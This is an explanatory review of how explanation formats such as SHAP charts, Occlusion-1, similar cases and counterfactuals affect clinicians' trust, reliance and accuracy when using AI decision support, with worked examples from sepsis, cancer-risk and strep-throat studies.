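# Explanation formats for AI decision support in medicine: feature attribution compared with richer explanations

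## Decision support, explanations and how their effects are measured

A clinical decision support system is software that uses information about a patient, such as laboratory results, a scan or an admission note, to advise a clinician on diagnosis, risk or treatment. Older systems applied rules written by experts, which a clinician could look up. Systems based on artificial intelligence (AI) learn from past cases instead, and often even their developers cannot tell why a particular patient got a particular answer. Developers have responded by adding explanations to the advice, but experiments with clinicians have had mixed results on whether these explanations lead to better decisions.

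Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers describing interfaces for health professionals and found that common forms of advice were diagnoses, suggested treatments and predicted numbers, such as a laboratory value or a chance of survival. Many interfaces also display the model's confidence in its answer, and some display its past performance on a group of patients. These figures help a clinician judge how much weight to give the advice, but they don't explain it, because a confidence of 85% doesn't show which findings produced the answer.

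### Who wants explanations, and why

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The interviewees in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations more in some situations than in others. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Another interviewee thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Several wanted explanations as a safety check when they had too much to take in.

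Developers want explanations so that they can catch a model that has learned the wrong thing. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues mention this use in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, but they also cite work in which explanations did poorly at exposing spurious correlations (patterns that hold in the training data for no medical reason).

Regulators treat explanations as a matter of human oversight. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. One condition, quoted in the law firm Haynes Boone's memo *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software must be intended to let a clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations",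 so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output, with help from any available interpretation tools. Nicolson and colleagues object that this assumes explanations improve oversight, when some clinicians in their own experiment did worse with them.

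### The formats

The choice of explanation is partly separate from the choice of model. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) attached four kinds of explanation to one model, which predicts from an intensive care admission note whether the patient will die in hospital. The explanations were scores for individual words, highlighted passages, similar earlier patients, and reasons written by a language model. Hou and Wang asked 32 clinicians which they preferred. Most experiments in this field use one or more of the following formats.

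- Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. For the numbers in a patient's record the scores often come from SHAP, a family of methods that computes Shapley values (a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added); for images they usually appear as a heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the prediction.
- An example-based explanation shows earlier cases, or parts of them, that the model treats as similar. A scan of a fetal head might appear next to one from a fetus known to be 30 weeks old.
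- A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output: with a temperature of 37.5 °C instead of 39 °C, say, the system would have advised sending the patient home.
- A concept-based explanation uses terms that clinicians already use, such as "irregular border" for a mole. Somebody usually has to define those concepts and label them in the training images first.
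- A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary language, and a large language model (an AI system that generates text) produces it.

Some systems show decision rules instead, in the form "if the patient is over 65 and short of breath, admit".

Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heat map shows where in the image the model was sensitive but not what it picked up there. A bright patch over a lung could reflect the texture of the tissue or the edge of a rib. Counterfactuals for images need a second model to draw the altered picture, and there are limited guarantees that the picture is medically plausible. With any explanation and the answer it accompanies, one can be wrong when the other is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note this complication in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice.

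The formats in the list above are normally local explanations, meaning that they explain one prediction for one patient. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across patients, such as which inputs matter most overall or how the predicted risk rises with one laboratory value when the other inputs stay fixed. Age may be the most important input across a whole hospital but contribute almost nothing to one patient's score. The disclosures that Frier Levitt list are global because they describe the software and its testing. Clinicians mostly want local explanations, according to *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies of health professionals' views. There is also a little evidence that local explanations have larger effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making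 in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinical participants each, and found one in which local explanations improved performance more than global ones and another in which they produced more agreement with the AI.

### Understanding, trust and the decision

An explanation could improve a clinician's understanding of the model, trust in it, or decision about the patient, but these often don't change together. For example, a cardiologist might learn from a chart that a model gives age a very large weight, trust the model less as a result, and still prescribe the treatment she had already planned.

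The decision is the easiest of these to score when the right answer is known. Accuracy is the proportion of decisions that are correct. When the answer is a quantity, such as the age of a fetus, researchers usually report the average size of the error instead.

Trust is an attitude, the clinician's belief that the system will help when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires that ask how far people agree with statements like "I trust the algorithm". Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the advice changes the clinician's decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift may accept advice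 from a system she distrusts, and a confident specialist may overrule a system he trusts.

Clinicians over-rely on AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice, so an increase in trust is not good in itself. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The physicians surveyed by Wagner and Schlippe said they valued explanations, but across all the explanation methods in the survey, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

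A study of an explanation's effects would ideally measure attitudes, behaviour and performance together. Of the 45 studies, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, but only five measured all three.

### Measuring reliance

Counting how often a clinician's final answer agrees with the AI's can overstate reliance, because the clinician might have given the same answer without help. A clinician who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway, for example, hasn't relied on an AI that also diagnoses it. Most researchers therefore record a first judgement before they show the advice, an arrangement called human-first; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis analysed did so at least once. Researchers can then measure how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and how often they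 kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

Human-first designs, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, have two drawbacks. People may anchor on their first answer, and in many real settings nobody records an independent opinion before the advice appears. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore built their analysis around the AI-first case, where the advice is present from the start. The order may affect performance as well as measurement. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first.

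For numerical estimates, the standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from a scan that a fetus is at 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 34 weeks, and settles on 33. The weight of advice is (33 − 30) / (34 − 30) = 0.75, meaning the sonographer moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the clinician kept the first estimate, and a value of 1 means the clinician adopted the AI's. Values can also fall below 0, when the clinician moves away from the advice, or above 1, when the clinician overshoots it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases where they were less than a week apart.

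The formula doesn't include the true gestational age. If the fetus was 33 weeks old, the sonographer's move was a good one, but if it was 31 weeks old, the same move, still scored 0.75, increased the error from one week to two. To distinguish these cases, Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the clinician's initial error. Moving towards the model counts as over-reliance if the model was further from the truth than the clinician was, and staying put counts as under-reliance if the model was closer. This avoids having to decide how close an estimate must be to count as "correct". However, if the true age were 31.5 weeks, a sonographer who moved from 30 to 31.5 would be exactly right and still be classed as over-relying, because the model's estimate of 34 was worse than the original 30. Nicolson and colleagues accept this oddity; their measure is based on whether the move was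 justified, not whether the estimate improved.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate counts

An explanation format that makes clinicians follow an AI's advice more often helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, so its net effect depends on how often the AI is right.

Clinicians follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice with format A, compared with 85% and 30% with format B. Rejecting right advice always produces an error, but rejecting wrong advice produces a correct answer only half the time, because the clinician still has to find the right diagnosis among several.

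| | A, AI right in 80 cases | B, AI right in 80 cases | A, AI right in 60 cases | B, AI right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 68 | 54 | 51 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 14 | 16 | 28 |
| Correct answers after rejecting wrong advice | 4 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Total correct | 76 | 75 | 62 | 65 |

Format A comes out one case ahead of format B with the better AI and three cases behind with the worse one. Per 100 cases of right advice, A produces 5 more correct answers than B. Per 100 cases of wrong advice, B produces 15 more than A, because it leads to 30 more rejections and half of those end in a correct answer. These gains balance when right advice is three times as common as wrong advice, which means the AI is right 75% of the time. If a hospital's patients are harder for the model than those in the experiment, the format that did better in the published study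 could therefore do worse at that hospital.

The totals also need to be compared with the AI's score on its own. With the better AI, clinicians using either format score below the 80 they would have got by accepting all of its recommendations, but with the worse AI, they score above the 60 it gets alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person's involvement makes decisions better than the AI's alone.

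Their analysis shows that, for decisions with two options, where overruling wrong advice always gives the right answer, how often people follow advice doesn't determine how accurate they are. Suppose the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows its advice seven times. The person scores 100% if those are the seven right recommendations, but 40% if they include all three wrong ones. The amount of reliance can't be inferred from accuracy either. Two explanations could each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one because people follow less advice but choose better which advice to follow, the other because they follow nearly all of it.

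In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the explanations may simply have made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong.

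Only 13 of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong advice. In 12 of the 45, the researchers simulated the AI and chose how often its advice was wrong, so any overall accuracy figure from those studies partly reflects that choice.

### The AI's answer without an explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs a group, or a stage, in which clinicians see the same answer from the same model without the explanation. If researchers only compare unaided clinicians with clinicians who get both an answer and an explanation, and the second group does better, the answer alone could have produced all of the improvement.

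Nicolson and colleagues had participants estimate fetal age from ultrasound images first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. Most of the improvement came with the estimate alone, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Without the middle stage, all of the improvement would have been attributed to the explanation. Because the stages ran in a fixed order, participants had already done the task twice by the last one, and the researchers suggest that this practice may explain some of the rise in confidence they saw. Randomly assigning people to different conditions avoids this problem but requires more participants.

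A prediction-only condition can also show that an explanation does harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones best when they saw the prediction alone. Written explanations made them follow the AI more, but much of the increase came on incorrect predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. This was an exploratory analysis, so the finding is tentative, but it offers a plausible reason why an explanation can change behaviour without changing accuracy.

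The following sections describe nine groups of experiments, selected from a much larger literature, and cover the formats more evenly than that literature does. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found 82 healthcare studies, published up to May 2024, in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Feature attribution appeared in 58 of them, examples in 14 and counterfactuals in 8, and only four studies explicitly compared different explanation methods. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. Among the larger studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with the AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

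## Shapley values for risk scores: sepsis and cancer risk

Feature attribution suits risk scores because the inputs are things clinicians already record, such as a lactate level, an age or a complaint of indigestion. A typical SHAP display lists the inputs with a bar beside each one. The bar's colour shows whether the input raised or lowered the predicted risk, and its length shows the size of the input's Shapley value.

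Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 and named their version SHAP. In a risk score, the inputs take the place of the group members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk.

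### How the calculation works

A hypothetical model predicts the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Its two inputs are low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A patient with neither has a predicted risk of 10%. High lactate alone raises it to 20%, low blood pressure alone to 15%, and both together to 40%.

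For a patient with both, the predicted risk rises by 30 percentage points, and lactate's share of that rise depends on which input is added first.

| Order | High lactate adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
| Blood pressure first | 25 points (15% to 40%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average | 17.5 points | 12.5 points |

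The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 30. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline risk, so a chart of them can start at the baseline and end exactly at the patient's risk.

With any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group. f(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when input i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, that share is always 1/2, which gives lactate (10 + 25)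 / 2 = 17.5.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input. A model with 15 inputs has 32,768 combinations, and one with 22 has about 4.2 million. SHAP software therefore uses shortcuts suited to particular kinds of model, or works from a sample of the combinations. Computing time can still be a problem. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, built an online tool to explain a cancer risk score and made SHAP optional for this reason.

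### What the contributions leave out

In the worked case, lactate adds 10 points on its own and the other sign adds 5. The remaining 15 points of the rise appear only when the patient has both signs, and the Shapley calculation splits them equally. Lactate's Shapley value is therefore 17.5 points, but the prediction would fall by 25 points, from 40% to 15%, if the patient's lactate returned to normal.

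The patient's true risk would not necessarily fall by that much either, because Shapley values describe the model rather than the disease. For example, paracetamol would lower a feverish patient's temperature, and perhaps the predicted risk of sepsis, without treating the infection. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* applied SHAP to models that identify sepsis in patients with various other illnesses, and warns against reading the values as causes or confirmed biological mechanisms.

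The contributions also depend on the baseline. Suppose the developers of the invented model had chosen a reference patient who already has low blood pressure, perhaps because the model is for a ward where most patients do. The baseline risk would then be 15%. High lactate would get all 25 points of the rise to 40%, and low blood pressure would get nothing, although neither the patient nor the prediction has changed. Rago and colleagues' reference patient was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker, so a 65-year-old's age contributed a lot, but it would have contributed nothing if the reference patient had also been 65.

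Correlated inputs can also lead to different Shapley values for models that make the same predictions. Creatinine and urea both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. One model might add 10 points of risk when creatinine is high and ignore urea, while another adds 10 points when either is high. If creatinine and urea always rise together, the models make the same prediction for every patient, but the first model's chart gives creatinine 10 points and urea none, while the second's gives them 5 each. A developer who retrained a model on slightly different patients could move from one chart to the other with hardly any change in the predictions. *Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model*, which describes a model for patients with septic shock, cautions that the ranking of inputs may change with the correlations among them, the number of inputs and the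 sample size.

Some versions of SHAP also run the model on highly implausible patients. Interventional SHAP, for example, fills in each absent input with values from reference patients, regardless of the patient's other inputs. This may produce a patient with failing kidneys, high creatinine and normal urea. The training data include few such patients, if any, but the model's predictions for them still affect the bars on the chart.

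### Reading the chart correctly

The Sepsis ImmunoScore is a sepsis test authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, it calculates a risk from up to 22 measurements, such as temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count, and puts the patient in one of four risk categories. The model is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, so a clinician can't tell why one patient scored higher than another by looking at the model. The tool's developers used interventional SHAP to calculate how much each measurement affected the score.

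Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested whether clinicians could understand the result. They showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the tool's screen for real, anonymised patients, with and without SHAP values, and assessed each person eight times. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments, or 98%. In all 240 they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with them.

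This is good evidence that doctors and nurses can read a SHAP display, even though the underlying quantity is abstract. It is much weaker evidence that the display helps them care for patients, because the study's two primary outcomes were correct interpretation and self-reported understanding. Somebody who correctly reads that lactate added 17.5 points still doesn't know whether 40% is the right risk for this patient, and the tool can be wrong. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an area under the curve of 0.81 in an external group of patients, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time. The remaining pairs are ranked in the wrong order, and nothing in the SHAP bars shows this.

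The unanimous preference is also hard to interpret. The alternative was the same screen with less information, and people often say yes when asked whether extra information helped them. A tougher test would have included patients whose scores were badly wrong and recorded whether clinicians noticed more of these errors with the SHAP values than without.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to warn when a patient with heart failure is about to get worse. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient, after a short introduction to each one. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP bar chart first, ahead of counterfactuals and a decision rule. They liked its colours and how quickly they could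 take it in.

Even with the introduction, seven of the 15 were unsure about something in the chart, such as the axis labels or the units. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. A brief explanation usually cleared this up. Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians need plain legends and practical guidance more than technical training.

Several requests were for comparisons that the chart didn't offer. A nurse, for example, wanted normal ranges. These differ from a SHAP baseline, which is often the model's average prediction over a set of reference patients, who may be ill. In the data behind this prototype, 95 of 173 sets of measurements came from patients whose heart failure had already worsened. If those data supplied the baseline, a blood value could be well above normal but better than the group's average, and its bar would show it lowering the predicted risk. A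 clinician who read the bar's colour as a sign of health would be misled.

Others wanted to see changes over time. One cardiologist said that for several measurements the trajectory matters more than a single value. Another said that "an 83% probability alone tells me little", but a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient at once. Researchers predicting which intensive care patients will soon need a breathing tube have designed SHAP displays to show such changes. Their model used ten measurements over seven hours, and they drew its SHAP values as a force plot (in which inputs push the prediction up or down), a bar chart and a colour-coded grid. In an online survey, 206 clinicians answered comprehension questions about the displays and rated them. They rated the grid as the most useful and the best fit with their work. As with the sepsis study, a hospital can't tell from these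 results whether any of the displays would lead to better decisions.

Some of the favourable comments in the German interviews are a reason for caution. Ten participants said that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. Such agreement may reassure a clinician that the model isn't relying on something absurd, but a model can give the right marker the most weight and still make a wrong prediction for the patient. When asked what the chart conveyed about the reliability of the prediction, nine of the 15 participants responded positively, although Shapley values carry no information about reliability. Haas and colleagues mention an earlier interview study that had already warned that SHAP can give a false sense of understanding and strengthen what the clinician already believes.

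Participants also readily linked the model's output to treatment, although neither SHAP charts nor counterfactuals show that changing a blood value would help the patient. One cardiologist said they would consider the SHAP chart when dosing medication. One counterfactual showed a lower predicted risk with higher haemoglobin, and a cardiologist worried that a colleague might respond by giving a transfusion, which would be the wrong step.

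### What general practitioners did with a cancer risk score

The QCancer experiments measured decisions as well as opinions. QCancer is a risk calculator for UK general practitioners (GPs) that estimates the chance that a patient with certain symptoms has an undiagnosed cancer. English guidelines recommend urgent referral to a specialist when that chance is 3% or more.

Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, first tested the score without any explanation of individual predictions. They gave 157 GPs 20 short descriptions of invented patients with possible bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated the risk and rated the likelihood of a referral on a five-point scale, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers. GPs changed their referral rating 26% of the time and switched their decision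 entirely 3% of the time. On average, the changes improved decisions by making them more consistent with the 3% threshold.

Half of the GPs had also read about how the algorithm was developed, which patients it was tested on and how accurate it was. This made them more positive about the algorithm but had no discernible effect on their referrals.

The GPs were not especially reluctant to use the score. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) analysed the risk estimates from the same experiment and found that, on average, GPs gave equal weight to their own estimate and the algorithm's (a weight of advice of about 0.5). In most earlier experiments, which often involved students and unimportant questions, people had favoured their own estimates. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) describes this tendency as one of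 the most consistent findings in research on advice.

One theory is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own judgement but not the adviser's. If so, an explanation should make them rely on the advice more. Pálfi and others tested this with GPs in a follow-up experiment published in 2023. They added a chart showing how much weight each of the patient's features had in the prediction, using the weights from QCancer's own formula. Rago and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that the chart did not improve GPs' trust in the algorithm or their uptake of its advice.

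This chart was closely related to a SHAP chart, though not one itself. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline. QCancer converts its sum into a percentage risk, so the numbers wouldn't match exactly, but a GP would see a very similar list of symptoms and risk factors with a bar for each. The result therefore suggests that charts of this kind may not change behaviour.

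There are at least two possible reasons. The researchers suspected that GPs had trouble understanding the chart, but the chart may also have explained something that wasn't holding GPs back. In a later experiment with 200 GPs, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, asked about values as well as risk. The algorithm's estimate lowered GPs' judgements of risk by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their likelihood of referral by only 0.06 on a scale from −2 to 2. Among the values measured, the strongest predictor of referral was how much a GP thought referrals benefit patients. How much worse the GP considered a missed cancer than an unnecessary referral also mattered, and the algorithm did not significantly reduce the influence of any of these values. A GP who thinks that missing a cancer is the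 worst possible outcome may therefore refer a patient with a 2% risk, no matter how clearly that risk is explained.

### Separating the content of an explanation from its format

Rago and colleagues investigated the first possibility, that people don't understand the charts. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler kind of feature attribution. Occlusion-1 changes one input to its baseline value, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the prediction changes. In the invented sepsis model, it gives high lactate 25 points (from 40% to 15%) and low blood pressure 20 points (from 40% to 20%).

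Each of these numbers is the change in the prediction if this one thing were different, which is a plain meaning that a SHAP value lacks. But the numbers no longer add up to the total rise, since 25 and 20 make 45 and the rise is only 30. In real cases the gap can be much larger. One patient in the experiment, a 65-year-old woman, smoked heavily, had indigestion, had lost her appetite and found it hard to swallow. QCancer put her risk of cancer of the stomach or oesophagus at 31.9%. The six Occlusion-1 values in her explanation sum to about 108 percentage points, because her symptoms and risk factors multiply each other's effects and each value includes the effect of the whole combination.

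Occlusion-1 values are simple enough that the researchers could also put them into words, as in "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". They did this with a fixed template and no language model. They didn't write a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to make it both faithful and comprehensible.

The experiment was run separately with 94 members of the public, standing in for patients, and 69 medical students, standing in for clinicians. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients. Half of the participants also saw Occlusion-1 charts for two other patients, and the other half saw Occlusion-1 text. After each explanation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood it and how much they would trust it. With the two Occlusion-1 formats pooled, the public and the students both rated Occlusion-1 about half a point higher than SHAP on understanding and about 0.4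 points higher on trust. The results were less consistent when each Occlusion-1 format was compared with SHAP separately.

| Average rating compared with the SHAP chart | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: Occlusion-1 chart | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| Understanding: Occlusion-1 text | +0.80* | +0.67* |
| Trust: Occlusion-1 chart | +0.39 | +0.57* |
| Trust: Occlusion-1 text | +0.46* | +0.23 |

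\* Statistically significant difference.

Only the text did significantly better than the SHAP chart on understanding, and it did so in both groups. Rago and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent advantage of Occlusion-1 probably came from people's preference for text, not from the simpler calculation. This is convincing for the public, who rated the Occlusion-1 and SHAP charts almost identically and rated the text about a point higher than the chart with the same numbers.

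The case is weaker for the medical students. Their gains of 0.51 for the chart and 0.67 for the text were similar, and a direct comparison found no difference, although with so few students it could have missed a difference of almost a full point. Their trust ratings, by contrast, rose significantly with the Occlusion-1 chart but not with the text. The students may therefore have been responding to the simpler content, but we can't tell from this experiment because it had no text version of SHAP.

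The cardiologists and nurses in the German interviews preferred a bar chart to a table of numbers and a written rule, and one of them said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". A busy specialist who looks at laboratory charts every day may want a different format from a member of the public reading about cancer risk for the first time. Preference may also be a poor guide to understanding in both groups. Rago and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lay people preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than written ones.

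Rago and colleagues tested understanding with two tasks. The first was to name the most important feature in the explanation, and 86% of the medical students and 72% of the public got at least three out of four right. The second was to choose, from four descriptions, what the percentage beside a feature meant, so guessing would give 25%. The students' odds of choosing correctly corresponded to a probability of about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, and only the result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than chance. The public did no better than chance with either. People could see which bar was longest without knowing what its length measured, and this is quite possibly also true of some of the clinicians who scored 98% on the sepsis display.

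However, the SHAP question may have been unfairly hard. The correct answer described "a representative importance" based on different configurations of the other features, which is vague even to someone who knows the formula. One wrong answer was that the percentage is the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. That is loose but fairly close to what a Shapley value is, so a student who understood the chart reasonably well might have picked it.

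## Strep throat screening: feature contributions, similar cases and accuracy figures

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of supporting information: a chart of feature contributions, pictures of similar patients, and a statement of how often the AI is right. A clinician who can't interpret the chart might do better with one of the other two.

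Strep throat is a bacterial infection that looks much like a viral sore throat, but antibiotics work only on the bacterial one. Clinicians normally tell them apart with a swab, which they can't take on a video call. The proposed AI would examine a smartphone photograph of the throat instead.

### The task and the screens

The 121 participants were 60 physician assistants, 48 physicians and 13 nurse practitioners, all of whom provided urgent or primary care by telehealth in the United States. Each judged eight cases drawn from real patients, using the patient's age, sex, symptoms and a photograph of the throat. For each case, they said whether the patient had strep, then chose supportive care, antibiotics or a test.

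For the first four patients, the screen showed the Modified Centor Score, a clinical prediction rule that estimates the likelihood of strep from age, fever, pus on the tonsils, tender lymph nodes in the neck and the absence of a cough. For the other four, it showed an AI's answer, "positive" or "negative", with one of the three kinds of supporting information, which Gomez and colleagues assigned at random.

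One group of 39 participants saw performance figures for the AI: its sensitivity (the share of patients with strep whom it identifies), its specificity (the share of patients without strep whom it correctly clears), and the chances that a positive or a negative answer is right. They also saw the same figures for a rapid strep test. Another 39 saw feature contributions, shown as one bar each for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and "strawberry tongue". Bars above zero supported a diagnosis of strep, and those below zero counted against it. The remaining 43 saw photographs of four other patients, two with the same predicted diagnosis as the current patient and two with the opposite diagnosis.

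All of these screens were mock-ups with no working AI behind them. The researchers wrote the answers themselves and made every one correct, without telling the participants. They used earlier interviews to choose performance figures that clinicians would probably find acceptable. The bars were part of the mock-up too, though a real system could calculate them with Shapley values. The researchers picked the two matching photographs by eye, whereas a real system would have to search an archive for them.

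### Where the formats tied and where they didn't

| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
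| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Participants' sensitivity was almost identical across the three formats, but their specificity differed. Those who saw feature contributions wrongly diagnosed strep in 35% of the patients who didn't have it, compared with 10% for those who saw similar cases, a statistically significant difference. The rate for participants who saw accuracy figures was in between and didn't differ reliably from either.

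One possible reason is that all four bars referred to signs of infection, so the chart may have made participants think about redness and pus even when the bars pointed to a negative diagnosis. The photographs let participants compare the patient's throat with those of people with and without strep. However, the researchers always chose similar photographs that supported the correct diagnosis. A real system that misdiagnosed a patient might retrieve photographs that supported the wrong diagnosis, which would make the mistake more convincing.

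Because the AI's advice was always right, agreeing with it and making the correct diagnosis were the same thing, so a format that led people to accept anything would have scored best. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, similarly note in their review of six studies that the experiment can't show how clinicians would perform when the AI is wrong. Similar cases were therefore better than feature contributions at getting people to follow good advice, but the experiment didn't test whether they reduce over-reliance.

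### The comparison with the Centor score

The comparison behind the jump in sensitivity from 0.10 to about 0.6 put the Centor score at a disadvantage. The AI gave an outright "positive", whereas the score gave a likelihood of strep, which was 11–17% for the patients who had it and 5–10% for those who didn't. Gomez and colleagues counted the higher range as advice to diagnose strep, but a clinician who reads "15%" and answers "negative" will be right for 85 out of 100 such patients.

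Rules like this one also have a different purpose. *Comparative Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Tool (“StrepApp”) with Clinical Prediction Scores* (Hamdy, Arjoune and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tools for ruling strep out, and *Comparing Lightweight Models for Physician-Consensus Pharyngitis Classification from Primary-Care Smartphone Images* reports that current guidance uses them to decide who may need a test. Participants also always used the score before the AI, and on different patients. If the four patients judged with the score happened to be harder, the score would look worse than it is.

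### Did the explanations do anything?

No group in the experiment saw the AI's answer alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any of the three formats. The closest substitute is the group shown performance figures, which were the same for every patient and gave no information about the throat in the photograph. This group found as many of the strep cases as the others. This suggests that people found those cases mainly because of the AI's answer, though the figures could have made them more likely to follow it.

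The other possibility is that the test was too small to separate the formats. It had enough participants to show that a large difference in sensitivity was unlikely. Given the spread of the results, the gap between feature contributions and either of the other formats was probably no more than about 0.11. But the test had too few patients to measure each participant's sensitivity finely. Only two of the four patients in the AI stage had strep, so a participant's sensitivity could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

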